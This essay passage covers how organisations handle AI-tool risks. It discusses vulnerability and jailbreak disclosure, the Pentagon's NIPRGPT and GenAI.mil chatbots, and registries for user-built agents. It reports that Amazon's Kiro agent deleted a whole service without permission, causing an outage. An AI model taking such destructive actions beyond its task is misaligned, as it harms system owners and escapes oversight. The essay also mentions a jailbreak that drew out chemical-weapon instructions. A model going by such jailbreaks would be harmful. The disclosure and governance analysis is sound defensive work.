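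The PHP team had the opposite problem in October 2026, when the danger was real and new but fixes weren't out yet. Researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif had found two flaws in PHP, which runs about three-quarters of the web. An attacker could use them to run programs on a website's server without logging in. Both flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, according to The Hacker News.

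The researchers and the PHP team had agreed to keep the details secret until fixes were ready, but the details leaked on 20 October, a day before the fixes came out. In between, site owners knew they were in danger but had no fix to install. A cautious owner could have limited access to her site until the fix arrived.

That response would have been large but proportionate, because an attacker could have taken over a whole server, while readers would have lost some access for about a day. The owner would also have known that she could reopen the site once she had installed the fix, whereas Anthropic's customers had no date for regaining access.

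Secrecy may have failed even earlier. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, three days before the leak. Either someone had already passed on the secret or an attacker had found the flaws independently. People who keep a flaw secret should therefore watch for attacks and be ready to publish the fix early.

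The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that even the title of a public code change can tell attackers where to look for a flaw. The guide says maintainers can legitimately announce that a security update is coming, so that users can prepare, if the announcement doesn't hint at the flaw.

The PHP team's researchers suspected a weakness in 2024 but couldn't see how anyone would exploit it, according to a report by the BBC's Joe Tidy quoted in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026). Other researchers later used OpenAI's models to work out a method. Unlike Log4Shell, which became less serious as defenders' tools improved, this flaw became more serious as attackers' tools improved. A firm should keep the reports it dismisses as impractical and test them again whenever a much better model appears, and an AI agent could do most of this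 work.

### How responses affect the next report

If the firm bans all chatbots because of the clerk's report about Tom, her colleagues will blame her for losing a tool they liked, and the next person who notices something odd will probably keep quiet. If the firm never answers her, she may decide that reporting is a waste of time.

AI developers have often not responded to researchers' reports. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed the developer SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automatic reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They add that a developer may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record of the danger could help someone sue it for negligence.

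OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, but people who join these programmes must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people publish their jailbreaks on X instead, where criminals can read them too.

In a 2016 survey organised through the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 percent of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not report a software flaw to its maker. Seventy percent expected regular updates about a flaw they had reported, but only 15 percent expected a payment. Regular updates cost a firm very little. People who had given up on reporting may have been less likely to answer, so the survey could understate researchers' frustration.

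Reporters also have more influence when they can publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. By early 2022, makers had fixed 93 percent of the 376 flaws it had reported under this rule since 2019. Few companies would ignore Google, so an unknown researcher may get fewer flaws fixed. Ninety days is too long for many faults in a hosted AI model, because the developer can correct them for every user at once.

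Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 order could make developers less open with the government about their models. The order may also tempt some companies to exaggerate problems in a rival's product, if a phone call can take that product off the market within a day.

But the pressure also improved at least one reporting channel. Anthropic opened a programme that lets anyone report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. People who report a jailbreak can tell other affected developers, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay them, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

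A firm can look for these effects in its own records. Suppose 30 of the 100 people who got a useful reply last year reported something else within twelve months, compared with 10 of the 100 who got no reply. The gap may arise because the firm ignored weaker reports from people who had less to contribute anyway, but a gap that large is still a good reason to start replying.

### Who should decide, and for how long?

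Developers have often been vague about how they would respond. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the published safety plans of twelve companies, found that most use phrases like "may consider" about steps such as pausing development. It was unclear who would make the final decision. The median company scored zero for having an executive dedicated to risk.

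In an ordinary firm, the security officer on duty should be able to suspend a tool immediately, just as a sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing. She should reply to the reporter within a day. The suspension should end after three days unless someone more senior who neither built the tool nor depends on it renews the suspension and writes down what evidence would justify restoring the tool. A month later, someone who took no part in the decision should review it and count both what users lost and any harm prevented.

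A developer needs an outside check too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that independent experts hear appeals about how severe a jailbreak is. The developer's leaders could overrule the experts, but they would have to sign off on doing so, and the overrulings would appear in published statistics.

A government should be able to make a developer withdraw a model, since the developer may wrongly refuse. Anthropic accepts this, but wants a process set out in law. I think such a law should require the government to give the developer its reasons within a day, in secret if necessary, and to test whether other public models can do the same thing. The order should expire after a week unless a court or an independent panel extends it. Under those rules, Fable 5 would have returned by 19 June unless the government had persuaded a court or the panel to extend the order.

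No such law exists yet, and the June executive order only sets up voluntary testing before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, so the next developer to receive a letter on a Friday afternoon, as Anthropic did, may understand it no better.

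## Turning user-built tools into supported ones

Useful tools probably disappear more often because their builder leaves than because someone withdraws them as dangerous. Suppose a buyer at a wholesaler builds an agent that reads suppliers' emails each morning and lists the deliveries likely to be late. Within two months, 30 colleagues rely on it, and then she changes jobs. When a supplier later changes its email layout, the agent drops that supplier from the list without warning, and her colleagues find out when the shelves are empty. Even if she had stayed, she might not have known how to fix the agent, since a chatbot wrote it for her.

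The technology department could take over the agent, but it could also ruin it. If the official version needs suppliers to fill in a form and half of them don't, the new list will be worse than the old one. The Pentagon made a similar but much more expensive mistake when it tried to replace FalconView, the pilots' mapping program. It has since had to decide what to do with several chatbots that began as experiments, and with a very large number of agents its staff have built.

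### The Air Force's experimental chatbot

In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory opened a chatbot called NIPRGPT to Air Force and Space Force staff, though people in the other services could also use it. It ran on the military's unclassified network and came from a software project in which service members build their own programs. The laboratory called it an "experimental bridge" to commercial products still undergoing security checks. Leaders also wanted to give troops an approved tool before they put sensitive data into public ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. More than 80,000 people tried it within three months, and 700,000 had used it by the time it shut down.

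DefenseScoop's *How things are going with the Air Force’s experimental NIPRGPT chatbot* describes the laboratory's early lessons. People mostly wanted help summarising documents, drafting them and writing code, and pilots as well as engineers asked for code. The laboratory also found that it had too little computing power. Amanda Bullock, who led its AI work, said she didn't expect NIPRGPT to be the long-term tool. When keen users asked for their own copy, her team often told them that a commercial product would suit them better.

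### Why the Army blocked it

The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025, along with some other early government chatbots. Its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that NIPRGPT had been "great for training", but he wasn't comfortable with its security when people were processing personal information and, in a couple of cases, sensitive contract data. The Army also has to keep official records and answer the public's requests for them, whatever tool its staff use. Another Army official, Gabriel Chiulli, described the block as part of a move from experiments to "doing AI for real", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

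The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) presents the Air Force's side. NIPRGPT had an authority to operate, the formal permission that military software needs before it can run on a network. A certified team of mock attackers had tested it, and its terms of use barred personal information. Both services could be right, because a rule against entering personal information doesn't stop a sergeant from pasting in a personnel file, and the Army would have to deal with the consequences if the file were a soldier's.

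The Army ran its own experiment, CamoGPT, which used open-weight models and could handle some classified data. By August 2025 it had 75,000 users and a team of eight, according to Comanse (2025) in *Army Intelligence*. The team hoped to turn it into a formal programme with lasting support. Instead, the Army chose a commercial service, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, as its main tool and returned CamoGPT to research, where staff use it to test agents before wider release. DefenseScoop's *Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out* quotes a spokesperson who said CamoGPT became popular because no official platform existed.

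That seems a sensible way to treat a successful experiment. Its builders can keep trying things, and 75,000 people no longer depend on a team of eight. But while NIPRGPT was free to units, the new service was free for only 30 days, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*. After that, units could buy tokens, the measure by which AI companies charge for use. A commander who pays for every attempt may approve only the ideas that look certain to work.

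### Three weeks to move out

On 9 December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for its whole workforce of about three million, starting with Google's Gemini. The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026, but moved the closure up to 31 December 2025, when the current contract ended. This gave users three weeks, including Christmas.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reports that NIPRGPT users would lose access to their chat histories and workspaces, and that their uploaded documents wouldn't move to GenAI.mil automatically. The Air Force told users to export or rebuild anything important but gave them no tool for exporting it. It also acknowledged in a memo that GenAI.mil might not meet every need.

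Many of the 700,000 probably lost little, because they had only tried the chatbot once or twice, and finished memos and slides should already have been in official storage. But if 5 percent had a workspace worth keeping and each spent three hours rebuilding it, that would be 105,000 hours of work. An export tool would surely have taken far less. People also lost some choice of models. NIPRGPT reportedly offered models from both Google and Anthropic, while GenAI.mil didn't add ChatGPT and Grok until 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

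Some of what people typed may also have been official records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which explains how to identify such records, came out nearly eight months after the shutdown.

The Pentagon's AI office repeated part of this in June 2026, when it closed GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. According to CDAO (2026), the replacement on GenAI.mil was still a test version that day, and the full version was due later in the summer. This time, however, the office was moving the data to the replacement.

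Anthropic handled a similar change better. When it launched Cowork for office workers, it kept Claude Code running, so nobody had to switch before the new product suited them. An employer that can't afford to run two tools for long can ask the 20 heaviest users of the old tool to do a normal week's work on the new one, and set the old tool's shutdown date after seeing what they couldn't do.

### Hundreds of thousands of agents

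GenAI.mil has grown quickly, though officials' figures conflict. James Mazol, a senior research official, said on 22 September 2026 that 1.7 million people had ever used it and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributed that higher figure to the department's top AI officer. A weekly count can't exceed the all-time total, so the lower figure may be out of date or the two officials may have counted different things. On either figure, more than half the workforce has tried it.

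In March 2026, the platform added Agent Designer, which lets people build an agent by describing what they want. They need no coding experience and can share the agent with their team immediately, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026). By mid-April, staff had built over 103,000 agents, an official says in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). In June, CDAO put the number at "hundreds of thousands". Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, which Google sponsored, gives more precise figures of 40,000 in the first week and over half a million since.

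The number of agents is a poor measure of how useful they are. In April, people started about 180,000 sessions a week (a session is one person using one agent once), or fewer than two per agent on average. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, so people probably use most of the others rarely or never. Some of the most popular agents draft routine documents, such as reports on the lessons of an exercise.

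Evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal. Jacob Glassman, a senior defence official, said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to produce its best report to Congress in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He didn't name the report and doubted anyone would have hard measures of all the time saved.

### Which rules cover these agents

The rules that apply to the agents are scattered across documents. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) lets staff use GenAI.mil for sensitive unclassified information but not for personal or health information. Users must check its output and are accountable for the result. A command needs approval before building a separate system. But the Marine Corps wrote these rules in January, before Agent Designer existed. In its AI strategy that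 month, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, also ordered a "playbook" for developing agents quickly and securely.

A broader instruction took effect on 8 September. According to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026), developers remain fully accountable for code AI writes for them and must treat it as unverified. A person must approve any AI-generated change critical to safety or security, and teams must record which models they used.

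The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) covers "all software throughout its lifecycle" apart from some early research. Its scope clause doesn't mention agents that people build without writing code. If the instruction does cover them, a finance officer who has never programmed is accountable for code she can't read, and checking just the first 103,000 agents for an hour each would take nearly 60 people a year. If it doesn't cover them, most of the protection has to come from the platform and from users' own care.

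Officials say the GenAI.mil platform provides central safety control. Its agents run under an authority to operate for sensitive unclassified data, and one official told Breaking Defense that this sets clear boundaries for them. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief AI officer, praised a team that was working on how to evaluate the safety and reliability of work involving AI. The team's work is welcome, but staff had already built 100,000 agents by then.

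### Joyce's three levels

Anthony Joyce, an Army strategist who teaches at its staff college, argues in *Every Soldier a Software Builder* (2026) that the Army can stop predicting which software soldiers will need. Instead, it can find the few agents and other tools worth keeping by watching what soldiers use.

At the first level, soldiers build whatever they like inside approved platforms. Each platform's tool registry automatically lists every new tool, along with its owner, the builder's unit, the problem the tool solves, the data it uses and its number of active users. One Army-wide registry combines these lists.

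A tool comes up for review when people still use it after 90 days, it ranks among the most used on its platform, and at least two separate organisations have adopted it. The builder doesn't have to apply. A data team in the unit first judges whether the tool helps and whether the unit can sustain it. If the tool could be useful more widely, an engineering command reviews it.

Tools that pass reach the second level, where an Army organisation becomes the named owner and engineers take over security, updates and repairs. At the third level, the whole force uses them. Before buying new software, officials would have to check the registry. They could then adopt a soldier's tool, develop it further, show it to companies as a working model of what the Army wants, or buy from outside if nothing suitable exists.

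A registry would have shown that thirty people were using the buyer's agent, which would have given the firm a reason to find a new owner before she left. Unlike amnesties and surveys, a registry doesn't rely on people to confess. But an automatic record wouldn't easily show what problem a tool solves, so the builder would have to describe it in a sentence. It would also miss anything people build outside the platform, such as a script on a laptop.

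Joyce proposes this scheme but reports no trial of it. A smaller firm would have to adapt it, because being "among the most used" means little when there are only 12 agents. The manager could instead ask after 90 days who would miss each one.

### What usage can't show

Joyce thinks good tools will survive without much management. Soldiers change posts, so a tool that only its builder can maintain will disappear. Busy people abandon tools that need constant attention. Better tools also displace worse ones, so a private's tool can replace a colonel's.

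These pressures favour tools that are easy to keep running, which may not be the most valuable. An agent that helps plan an evacuation might have ten users and run twice a year, but it could matter more than one that formats 5,000 memos. The evacuation agent would never rank among the most used tools, and a tool for one unit's unusual equipment would never spread to a second organisation. Builders and commanders should therefore be able to nominate tools as well.

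Usage is also weaker evidence when people can't refuse. Glassman said staff were "pressurized" to use GenAI.mil, and a colonel can order his staff to use his agent instead of one a private built. Joyce would make builders eligible for awards of up to $25,000 when their tools save money. This would encourage some people to build useful tools, but it would also lead a few to exaggerate their savings.

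A rough calculation shows when support is worth paying for. Suppose an agent saves each user ten minutes a week for 46 weeks a year. At $40 an hour, that is worth about $307 a year per user. If maintaining the agent properly takes $30,000 of an engineer's time a year, it needs about 98 users to justify the cost. The firm should adopt the agent if it has 200 users, but if it has only 20, the firm should leave it with the team and make sure somebody there is responsible for it.

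None of this shows whether a tool is safe. People can like an agent that leaks data, since they may never see the leak. A bad agent can also cause harm during the 90 days before its first review. If people use an agent 20 times a day and it makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses, the chance of at least one such mistake before that review is about 83 percent.

### When an agent inherits its platform's approval

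Joyce can review tools late because he relies on inherited approval, which means that anything built inside an approved platform also counts as approved. Without it, soldiers would face a security process that could take months or years, and hardly anyone would build a small tool.

Letting tools inherit the platform's approval works well for protections that the platform supplies to every tool, such as encryption, logins and a record of who did what. If the platform is safe for storing supply records, a soldier's agent that summarises them there inherits that safety. But if another soldier's agent uses the same records to place orders, the platform's approval can't show whether that agent orders the right parts.

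Sharing an agent can also expose data if it runs with its builder's access rights, because a colleague who uses it may be able to read files that only the builder should see. The Air Force warned NIPRGPT users that several harmless documents may reveal something sensitive when combined. One organisation may also not accept another's approval, as the Army's block shows.

A civilian example from Amazon shows what can happen when an agent has more power than its task requires. Breaking Defense, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's agent Kiro was supposed to upgrade a software service but deleted the whole service to start again, without needing anyone's permission, and caused a 13-hour outage. Kiro was Amazon's own product, so a review of user-built tools wouldn't have covered it. But the account suggests that even a company with great technical expertise can fail to limit what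 an agent may do on a system the company knows well. An office worker who builds an agent in an afternoon is less likely to think of that limit.

### Adding risk triggers to the registry

A registry that records what each tool can do, as well as how many people use it, could start a review for reasons other than popularity:

| What has happened | Why it matters | What the centre should do |
|---|---|---|
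| An agent gains the right to send, buy, delete or change something outside its own folder | A mistake can take effect before anyone checks it | Review it before first use |
| An agent starts using personal, medical or contract data, or combines several sources | The result may be more sensitive than the platform allows | Check the data before anyone shares the agent |
| People share an agent that uses its builder's access rights | Others may see what only the builder should | Make it run with each user's own rights |
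| An agent begins to affect pay, safety or decisions about people | Those affected never chose to take part | Require a named person to check its results |
| Hundreds of agents copy one template | Small risks add up across all the copies | Review the template once for everyone |
| The model or a connected service changes | Earlier tests may no longer apply | Repeat the tests |
| The owner leaves | Nobody will notice or repair a fault | Stop the agent acting by itself until it has a new owner |

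The platform already controls most of these permissions, so it could trigger many of the reviews automatically. If 2 percent of 300,000 agents could act outside their own folders, reviewers would have 6,000 to check. At an hour each, that would take about three people a year, which is manageable for an organisation as large as the Pentagon. Reviewers could leave the other 98 percent alone unless another event on the list occurred.

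A flaw report should also start a review. Whoever receives the report could then use the registry to find every other agent with the same template or connection, which would be impossible if each agent existed only in its builder's account.

### Handing a tool over

A tool's new owner needs to understand how it works. For the delivery agent, the buyer should write down which emails it reads, what instructions she gave it, which mistakes she has seen and how she checks the list. She should also save 20 old emails with the correct answers, so that her successor can test the agent after every change. While she is still there to help, the firm can break something on purpose and see whether the successor can repair it from her notes.

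The firm should keep the instructions and test cases outside the product where she built the agent. In 2026, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems after a dispute over how it could use them. A court later ruled against the department, but anyone who had built something on those products would have needed a copy elsewhere. GenAI.mil offers staff models from several companies, but they may not be able to move an agent from one company's builder to another's.

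The new owner should change as little as possible at first. If the technology department wants suppliers to use a form, it can make the form optional and keep accepting emails. The buyer, or one of the 30 users, should have a say in what changes next, and a small fix should still take days rather than months.

### How to tell that adoption is failing

The firm can check the registry for the first sign. If people use 400 agents every week and the owners of 60 have left, the firm has 60 tools that could fail the way the delivery agent did.

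Another sign is that people stop using a tool after the technology department takes it over. Suppose 900 people used an agent when the department adopted it, and 300 use it six months later. The work may have changed, but if the registry lists 15 new agents for the same job, the department has probably removed something people needed. Those new agents are a good guide to what it was.

A long queue is also a problem. If 50 tools qualify for review in a year and only three get an owner, the firm will soon lose useful tools even though they are in the registry.

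The opposite failure is never removing agents from the registry. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, worries about running short of computing power as people put AI into everything. The firm can archive an agent that nobody has opened for 90 days, after warning its owner. It should archive the agent's instructions and test cases too, so that someone who needs the agent twice a year can restore it the same day.
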